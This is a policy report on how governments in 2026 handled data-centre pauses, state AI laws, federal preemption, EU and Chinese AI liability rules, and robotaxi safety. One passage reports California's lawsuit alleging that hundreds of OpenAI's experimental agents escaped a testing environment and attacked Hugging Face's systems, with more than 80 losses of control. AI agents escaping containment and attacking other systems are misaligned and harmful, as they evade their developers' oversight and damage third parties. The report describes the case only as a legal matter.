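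Even so, the pause gave the state leverage. Developers had ignored the earlier survey when there was no consequence for doing so, but once they needed the state's permission to switch on, most cooperated. By early December, 95% of the projects in the audit had answered more than 250 questions. They were much less willing to make their answers public. ERCOT asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish, and only six had shown any willingness by 3 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

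President Trump said Abbott's pause was a mistake because "there are other communities that want it". This is the usual warning about regulatory competition, but it did not persuade Abbott, whose spokesman replied that Texans must come first. Abbott's campaign said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had already accepted his standards, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Texas governor's data center moratorium prompts calls for special legislative session* (2026). The campaign had an incentive to say this, but those companies were unlikely to leave the country's fastest-growing market because of a questionnaire.

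### The election and what followed

Abbott was running for a fourth term. In a June poll that Reason cites, 56% of Texas voters opposed data centre construction in their community. CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race* reports that by October, 79% of likely voters supported limits on the number of data centres in the state. The polls used different questions, so the 23-point difference does not measure growth in opposition, but both results gave a candidate good reason to support restrictions. Nationally, 42% of registered voters told Reuters/Ipsos that limiting construction of AI data centres was very important or the most important issue for them.

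His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, dismissed the pause as an attempt to save his job. She promised to stop all data centre approvals until the legislature passed new protections, and also to end the industry's tax breaks and give communities a say over new sites. She won on 3 November. Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) explains that a governor can probably impose the halt alone, but the other promises need legislation. Democrats will control the Texas House, while Republicans will keep the state Senate by 19 seats to 12.

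On 13 November, ten days after Abbott's defeat, his office told the environmental regulator that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centres affect communities. The regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November, although the full audit was not due until 10 December. Kathryn Guerra of the campaign group Public Citizen objected that the regulator had resumed permitting without sharing the findings or explaining how it would use them, according to KRWG's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

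Ohio also approved projects after electing a governor who had promised a halt but before that governor took office, so a promised moratorium can speed up approvals before it begins. In the village of Ashville, voters rejected a deal with a data centre developer by 1,469 to 331. Sixteen days later, a state board approved the developer's 800-megawatt gas plant to power the site. At the same meeting, it approved a larger plant for another data centre. Together, the two plants more than doubled the on-site gas capacity that Ohio had permitted for data centres. Cleanview's *Ohio Regulators Just Approved a Data Center Gas Plant* adds that Texas had recently approved about 5 gigawatts of such plants.

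The grid pause in Texas still appeared to be in force in early December. ERCOT was due to file its reports by 10 December, and the utility regulator planned to discuss them a week later. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January, and the legislative session ends on 31 May.

### How much construction is at risk?

Nine states have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause on new data centres. Those states hold 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, 88.4 of it in Texas, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*. Investors took the threat seriously. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* reports that shares in the data centre company CoreWeave fell by almost 19% and Oracle's by 9% in the days after the election.

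The likely delay is much smaller. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that the United States will add 121 gigawatts of data centre capacity from 2027 to 2030. By its estimate, a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 will delay about 3 gigawatts of that. If the pauses continued for another year, they would delay more than 10 gigawatts, and total capacity at the end of 2029 would be about 170 gigawatts instead of 177.

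The estimates differ so much because most planned data centres either will not be built or no longer need approval. Only 16% of the capacity that Rystad expects still needs approval. In Texas, about 25 gigawatts is already under construction, according to figures Zeitlin cites from the research firm Modo Energy. Hinojosa's halt would probably cover only new permits, and some developers may apply early to avoid it. Slow construction is a bigger obstacle than politics, since it delays nearly a third of the capacity expected in 2027 and 2028 past its planned year.

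Rystad Energy thinks stricter financial terms for grid connections will have a more lasting effect. For contracts signed from January 2027, Virginia will require 14-year commitments and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt site. States that together account for over half of planned capacity have similar rules. Speculators without customers would struggle to meet these terms, but companies that have already bought their chips may welcome them because they shorten the queue for connections. New requirements are therefore not always a victory for opponents of data centres.

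### Ireland's reversal

Ireland moved in the opposite direction to Texas. Its grid operator effectively stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin in 2021 because it feared they would overload the system. By 2024 data centres used more than a fifth of the country's metered electricity. The freeze ended in December 2025, when the energy regulator began to allow new connections for data centres that provided their own generation or storage, on site or nearby.

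Ireland's new terms let data centres connect again, but they also dealt with the problem that had caused the freeze, so the change is not clear evidence that a small country could not hold out against its competitors. If a 100-megawatt data centre comes with 100 megawatts of generators that it can run during a shortage, the grid operator can connect it without risking blackouts for everyone else. Ireland also requires new data centres to match most of their annual consumption with new Irish renewable power, phased in over several years. Earlier data centres did not face these requirements.

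| Place | What it halted | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Approvals above 20 MW, for 18 months | Governor vetoed it in April |
| New York | New discretionary environmental permits at 50 MW or more, for one year | In force |
| Texas, grid | Permission to switch on at 75 MW or more | No sign that it has ended |
| Texas, environmental permits | Air and stormwater permits for data centres | Ended in November |
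| Dublin area | New grid connections | Ended in December 2025, with new conditions |

### Who loosened and who tightened

A president can count the whole country's compute as a gain, but many of the burdens of data centres fall on the places that host them. This explains much of the split between Washington and the states, and why West Virginia had to take away its counties' power to refuse data centres. Local governments often do not expect enough in return to accept those burdens. A Brookings report cited by The Regulatory Review found that data centres create some local jobs, but fewer than many supporters claim.

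Scarce electricity made it easier for governments to be strict. Texas could reject most of the 474 gigawatts requested and still have more serious applicants than it could connect. West Virginia had few projects and could not be so selective. But governments can also be strict without a long queue. Maine's legislature voted for a moratorium even though the state had no rush of developers comparable to Texas's.

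Elections explain the timing of these decisions better than electricity does. Abbott called the state an epicentre of AI a year before the vote, halted grid approvals three months before it, and let environmental permits resume less than two weeks after losing. In Ohio, the Republican candidate for governor, Vivek Ramaswamy, also promised to halt new approvals on his first day, according to Cleanview's *Voters Will Soon Decide the Fate of America's Trillion Dollar AI Buildout* (2026). When both parties' candidates promise a halt, the industry cannot avoid one by backing one candidate over the other.

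States also seem to be copying each other's restrictions. When legislators in New Mexico proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". After New York and Texas acted, Deb Haaland, the Democratic candidate for governor, adopted the idea in September and has promised to order a pause on her first day in office. One supporter of the moratorium chairs the state House finance committee and was an early backer of Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre site for Oracle and OpenAI, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). New Mexico's politicians faced similar complaints from voters and prepared their own halt instead of trying to attract developers leaving Texas.

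### Have projects moved?

There is little evidence so far that the halts have driven projects to other states or countries. Rystad expects most of the delayed capacity to be running by the end of 2030, which suggests that developers will wait. The falls in share prices show that investors expected the election to hurt these companies, but they don't show that anyone had chosen a different site. Elon Musk, who had supported Abbott, wrote the next morning that data centres in space looked "pretty appealing".

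A shrinking list of planned projects is not good evidence of relocation either. When the utility company Exelon introduced rules to filter out unserious applicants, its expected data centre demand fell by 40% in one quarter, according to Reason. Many of those projects may never have been serious plans. The Texas pause had also lasted only four months by early December, so few developers would have had time to give up a site there and build elsewhere.

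Light regulation probably helped bring projects to Texas, as the Hill County official said. Developers therefore seem to respond to differences in rules, as the prediction requires. The prediction's second step is that governments loosen their rules to win developers back, and American states have mostly not done this in 2026. Instead, Arizona, Illinois and Ohio have frozen tax incentives, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, and a senior Texas legislator plans a bill to repeal his state's sales tax exemption.

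This is strong evidence that competition between regions does not always quickly loosen construction rules. It is much weaker evidence about competition between nations. The American, British and Indian governments all made construction easier or cheaper, and no major power stopped building. Australia plans national standards for where large data centres go and how much power and water they use, but such standards can coexist with rapid growth.

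The record also doesn't test Shulman's prediction about a world in which AI multiplies incomes. Texan voters in 2026 weighed higher bills and a dry reservoir against a modest number of jobs, and a government in the Northland game with so little to gain would also choose strict rules. Voters have lost very little from the halts so far, because construction that already had permits has mostly continued.

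## Have governments loosened liability law and the rules on AI developers?

Between May 2025 and March 2026, Republicans in Washington tried three times to stop American states from regulating AI, citing the need to beat China. By early December 2026, Congress had not overridden any state AI law. States risked less by setting strict rules for AI developers than for data centres, because most of a state's AI laws still apply to a developer that moves away but continues to serve the state's residents.

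### From a ten-year moratorium to an executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the clause so that states would risk losing some federal broadband money if they kept regulating AI. Seventeen Republican governors objected to the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise collapsed and he was sure to lose.

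President Trump tried again in December with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he declares that the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that companies need freedom from cumbersome regulation to win. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and deny the states that passed them part of their broadband funding.

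The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. The commission sought comments on a draft in July 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, replied that the commission has no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

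Rivalry with China does not explain which state rules the order targeted. Trump told the officials drafting a national law to leave state rules on data centres alone, apart from general permitting reforms, even though compute matters at least as much in a race as disclosure rules do. Voters dislike data centres, and AI companies have reasons for wanting one national rulebook that do not depend on China. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting requirements weigh most on small businesses and could make some services withdraw from a state.

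Federal pressure, not competition with a neighbouring state for business, stopped an AI bill in Utah. The bill, proposed by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then failed in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later beat a sitting senator in a primary by more than two to one, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

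### Who pays when a criminal uses the model?

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress to limit states' power to regulate AI, which the order could not do. The Los Angeles Times article *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* reports that, under the White House's legislative framework, states could not regulate AI development or penalise developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct" involving their models. States would keep their general laws against fraud and their control over where data centres go.

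Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write thousands of convincing messages, steals $3 million from pensioners and disappears. The victims might sue the developer for negligently omitting a cheap precaution, such as blocking obvious bulk requests, and the state attorney general might seek a fine. The framework would rule out the fine. It would also end the victims' claim if "penalise" includes paying damages, which Congress would have to settle.

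The law firm Proskauer calls the proposal "something like a liability shield", though its wording differs from Section 230's protection for websites. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* objects that state law has long held manufacturers responsible for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely. Without that responsibility, a developer would have less reason to make its model hard to misuse. But the shield would not cover a model's own mistakes. If an AI system prescribed the wrong dose, no third party would have broken the law, so the patient could still sue.

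The general laws that the framework preserves may offer less protection than they seem to. Just Security accuses the industry of telling legislators that existing law is enough, then arguing in court that it does not apply. In cases over suicides and violence, developers have argued that a chatbot is a service, which would put it outside product liability, and that they owe no duty of care to users who treat it as a therapist. Defendants usually try every available argument, so this is weak evidence of bad faith, but legislators still have good reason to check what courts decide before relying on existing law.

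### The FRONTIER Act becomes a floor

Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, wrote a more detailed proposal. Their June 2026 draft would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against it. On 23 July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which would have imposed federal duties on the most advanced developers and stopped states from adding their own on the same subjects. The duties increase with a company's size, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

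| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit |
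| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion, over the same period | Give a licensed private verifier continuing access |

The verifiers resemble the private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed. A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. Under the bill, a catastrophe includes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

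Verifiers would apply a permissive standard. A developer would pass if its precautions ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion of benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the developer would pass even if it had skipped a $1 billion precaution that would remove most of the danger.

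As drafted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also let officials raise the 10^26 compute threshold but not lower it. As software improves and the same capability needs less compute, a company could build an equally powerful model below the threshold and have no obligations under the Act.

The July version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at laws in California, New York and Illinois. The clause would have left negligence, product liability and rules for deployers in place, so it threatened state safety duties much more than injured people's right to sue.

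On 19 November Trahan published a new summary that changed the clause to floor preemption, which lets states keep stricter rules. If the federal law gave developers seven days to report a serious incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would still apply, but the federal deadline would replace California's 15-day one. The comparison would be harder if a state required faster reports but exempted more companies, because someone would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall.

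Democrats had won both chambers sixteen days earlier, which explains the redraft better than any change in the race with China. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. A federal floor would give companies much less of what they wanted, because states could still write stricter rules.

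### Colorado's retreat

Colorado is the best American example of a government loosening its AI law under pressure. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. In April 2026, before the Act took effect, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it. In its complaint, the company accused Colorado of putting its own politics ahead of "American AI dominance", according to Kiowa County Press' *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the Justice Department then joined the case, the department's first intervention against a state AI law.

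The AI race featured in the politics of the lawsuit but not in the Justice Department's legal argument. The department claimed that the Act breached the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly by allowing discrimination in the interest of diversity (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). On 27 April a magistrate judge paused enforcement. Legislators introduced a replacement four days later, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May, before any court had decided whether the original was constitutional.

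Colorado's new law drops the duty of care, impact assessments and compulsory risk-management programmes. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system will influence an important decision about them, and explain the decision if it goes against them. But Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that the law is far from deregulatory. The law removes exemptions for banks and narrows those for health care organisations. It also applies whenever a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision, whereas the old law required it to be a substantial factor.

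It also changes who pays for discrimination. Suppose a bank's AI system unlawfully refuses someone a loan. A court awards the applicant $100,000 under existing anti-discrimination law and finds the developer 60% at fault and the bank 40%, so the developer owes $60,000 and the bank $40,000. Neither can use a contract to pass its share to the other, so both have a reason to test the system. But if the developer is bankrupt, the bank does not have to cover the developer's share, and the applicant gets only $40,000.

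Competition for business probably contributed to the change. Many in the technology industry had warned that companies would avoid Colorado because of the original Act, according to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Polis was receptive to such concerns and had even supported the ten-year moratorium, according to EPIC. In the autumn of 2025, months before xAI sued, he had convened the group that recommended the new law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. The lawsuits therefore seem to have hurried a change he already wanted. Nobody has shown that a significant number of companies were leaving.

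### States that added duties

California has the most to lose if AI companies leave. It attracted $366 billion of AI venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the boom helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Yet since January 2026, the state's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and has protected whistleblowers.

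New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The final law is looser than the original bill but stricter than the state's previous rules. This result resembles Magnuson's race to the middle, in which states settle on rules that companies already know.

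Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster says is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law, SB 5, after the CCIA asked him to veto it and warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment".

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A state can also act against a developer without passing an AI law. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack by its experimental agents on another AI company, Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this only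 when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI has also admitted to the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and he says OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Public nuisance law, in California's Civil Code since 1872, covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Courts more often apply it to pollution or dangerous buildings. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

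The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. Each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if the court counted 80 losses of control, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million Californians whom the company had misled. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. Such an order could slow the company down more than most AI statutes would.

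OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has yet ruled on the claims, and judges may decline to apply nuisance law to software testing, which is well outside its usual scope.

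The White House's proposed shield would not clearly have protected OpenAI, because its own agents carried out the attack. The framework's other rule, that states may not regulate AI development, would have given the company a better defence, because an order about testing regulates development. The FRONTIER Act would probably allow the suit because it does not override general laws.

Republican officials have sued as well. Florida's June 2026 complaint against OpenAI has ten counts, including negligence and product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. If a court accepts that ChatGPT is a product, Florida may not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. The Florida Attorney General blames the alleged harm to users on OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". Florida is thus using the race as evidence of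 recklessness, although it is treated in Washington as a reason to spare developers from liability.

### What European claimants gain and lose

The EU has made it easier to sue over defective software, but it has also abandoned one planned protection and postponed others. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, though a substantial update or an AI system's continued learning can bring them under the new rules.

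Suppose prescribing software that goes on sale in January 2027 injures a patient in Lyon. She can claim compensation from its maker without proving carelessness, but she must show that the software was defective and that the defect injured her. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to hand over evidence, and it can presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. If the maker is outside the EU, she can sue the importer.

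The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover the loss of a job opportunity when a screening system wrongly rejects an applicant, who must rely mainly on national law and existing rules against discrimination. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, so it never became law.

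The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires records, testing and human oversight for high-risk systems. These requirements can also help claimants, because under the Product Liability Directive a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Postponing the requirements therefore postpones one way of proving a defect, though other safety laws still apply to medical devices.

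The EU's postponement came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. For high-risk systems used in hiring, education and credit, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into medical devices and similar products, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The EU also added two new prohibitions and did not roll back any duty that already applied.

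| Change | Patient injured by prescribing software | Applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Need not prove carelessness; can get evidence more easily | No help with the lost job |
| AI Liability Directive withdrawn | Little loss against the maker; misses easier proof against a careless user of the software | Misses easier access to evidence and easier proof of causation |
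| High-risk duties postponed | Waits until August 2028 if the software is part of a medical device | Waits until December 2027 |

### Did competition cause the European changes?

The Commission announced the likely withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive on 11 February 2025, the same day JD Vance attacked European regulation in Paris. It must have prepared the announcement before he spoke, though it already knew Washington's views. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The Commission's stated reason was that governments were unlikely to agree. A European Parliament committee had called the directive premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that technology companies had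 also been pressing for simpler rules. The evidence suggests that competition contributed to the withdrawal of a proposal that was already failing.

The EU had a practical reason to postpone the AI Act's duties. The technical standards that companies were supposed to use to show compliance were not ready, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. A company whose hospital system must by law be accurate, for example, needs to know how to measure accuracy and what score is enough. But the Commission proposed the delay as part of a wider effort to make European business more competitive, and a government less worried about falling behind might have told companies to do their best without standards. Competition therefore probably made the delay easier to accept. December 2027 will be a better test of competition's influence, because a lack of standards should no longer be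 a reason for delay.

The EU kept the revised Product Liability Directive, which it adopted in October 2024. Competition put little pressure on it to drop the directive, because foreign companies that sell in Europe face the same liability as European ones.

### China's rules between draft and final version

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on generative AI. The final version followed in July and was much less demanding:

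| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research and development as well as services to the public | Only services to the public in mainland China |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
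| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Remove it, correct the model and report it; no three-month limit |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if no other law applies | No separate fine; existing laws apply |

Competition is a plausible reason the final rules were looser than the draft. Chinese companies were trying to catch up with OpenAI, and the ministries responsible for industry, science and economic planning joined the internet regulator in issuing them. These bodies also promised in the rules to give equal weight to development and security. But the draft required developers to guarantee that a language model's output would always be true, which none could do, and a sensible regulator might have dropped that requirement even if China had been ahead.

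The Chinese government kept the controls that mattered most to it politically. Providers must still uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment, such as the one that delayed Baidu's chatbot. The government seems to have been more willing to loosen requirements that slowed research than those that limited what the public could read.

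China has since added rules without returning to the 2023 draft. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, brought AI into that law. It commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, and calls for better ethical standards, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It also raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches of network security to 10 million yuan. But the government has not passed a comprehensive AI law, which was in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025.

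Chinese courts are still working out who should bear the cost of AI errors. In one case, a chatbot gave a user incorrect information about a university campus and told him he would get 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. He sued the provider, but the Hangzhou Internet Court treated the chatbot as a service, applied a negligence standard and rejected the claim, reasoning partly that strict liability could hold back the industry. The EU's new directive would treat the chatbot as a product, but the user would probably have lost in Europe too, because the wrong answer had not injured him, damaged his property or destroyed his data.

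## Driverless cars and AI prescribing as tests

A mistake by a driverless car or an AI prescribing system can injure someone, while a chatbot's wrong answer about a campus rarely does. American states have competed to host companies that automate driving and prescribing, so both uses show what happens to safety rules when a state wants the business and its residents bear the risk.

### Arizona, Uber and the Tempe crash

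In August 2015 Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, ordered state agencies to support tests of self-driving cars on public roads. A licensed driver authorised by the company still had to monitor each car, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. Ducey also wooed Uber away from California, as GBH's *Arizona governor helped make state wild west for driverless cars* (2018) recounts.

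California required a permit to test self-driving cars. In December 2016 Uber began testing in San Francisco without one, arguing that the rule did not apply because its cars needed too much human attention. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) advertised that "there are no special permits or licensing required". This is an unusually clear case of a company moving to avoid a rule, but a test programme is easy to move because it does not depend on local customers.

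On 1 March 2018 Ducey went further and allowed cars with nobody behind the wheel. According to Digital Watch's *Arizona and California allow fully autonomous cars on public roads*, these cars had to obey traffic law and federal vehicle standards, and reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, if their driving system failed.

Seventeen days later, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also set the Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off while Uber's system was driving. The operator who was supposed to intervene was apparently watching a television show on her phone.

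Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, and the company closed its Arizona programme that May. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family (FreightWaves, *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*), so no court decided what it owed or what precautions it should have taken.

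The suspension applied only to Uber, so other companies kept testing. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that in November 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, blamed the distracted operator and Uber's "ineffective safety culture". *Agency decries robotic car tests* (Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2019) reported that the NTSB also urged Arizona and other states to make companies apply before testing and submit a plan for managing risk and inattentive operators.

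Arizona responded to the crash mainly by setting up a research institute with industry and universities to study safety. It removed one careless company but did not make its general rules much stricter. Ducey's chief of staff told the Arizona Daily Star that allowing the tests had not been wrong. In 2021 the legislature wrote much of the 2018 order into law, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*.

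Arizona did gain some lasting business. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and still operates there. But by November 2025 it was also providing more than a million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). California's permit requirements did not keep Waymo away, because a taxi company has to meet the state's rules to carry passengers there.

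### How much safer are Waymo's cars?

*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Waymo ran driverless taxis in 15 metropolitan areas. The company had more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

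The meaning of that figure depends on the human drivers in the comparison. Waymo's published method calculates a human crash rate by dividing the number of crashes in police records by the miles people drive in the areas where Waymo operates. It gives more weight to the places where Waymo's cars drive most, because a mile in a busy city centre is riskier than one in a quiet suburb. It then raises this rate because people do not report every crash to the police. The data on Waymo's own crashes come from reports it must send to federal regulators, and these include many minor crashes.

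Suppose police record 3 injury crashes per million miles in a city but miss 32% of them, which is close to a federal estimate for the whole country. The true rate is then about 4.4. If driverless taxis have 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, that is 82% lower than the adjusted human rate and 73% lower than the unadjusted one. The adjustment affects the size of the advantage, but an error in it is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

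The human average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars without automatic braking. That makes it a fair comparison for estimating what would happen in a city if robotaxis replaced ordinary traffic. But many Waymo passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober professional driver, so the safety gain from those trips is probably smaller than 82%.

Even 270 million miles is too few to say much about deaths. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would average only about three over that distance. One death more or fewer would change the comparison a great deal.

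Crash counts are less informative than Waymo's comparison because they depend on fleet size. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 crashes recorded for autonomous vehicles in California by 19 November. But Waymo has by far the largest fleet, so it would have most of the crashes even if its cars were the safest. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per mile fell.

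### California's freeway bar

A low average crash rate can hide a dangerous weakness in one situation. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. It stopped in May 2026 after its cars repeatedly entered construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June to fix the problem, and resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

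On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from driverless operation on freeways, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the faults.

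Waymo said the Burlingame incident caused no collisions or injuries, so California acted before anyone was hurt, whereas Arizona suspended Uber only after a death. California could act this quickly because its permits let officials restrict one kind of driving without stopping the rest of the service. Waymo then paused freeway rides in other states too, so passengers in Phoenix, Miami and Austin lost them even though their own officials had not restricted them. California's rules therefore affected the company's behaviour outside the state, as its exhaust rules have done with carmakers.

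California had acted more severely in 2023 against Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. A human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits, saying in part that Cruise had withheld information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept expanding in California, so enforcement against Cruise did not push its main competitor to a more lenient state.

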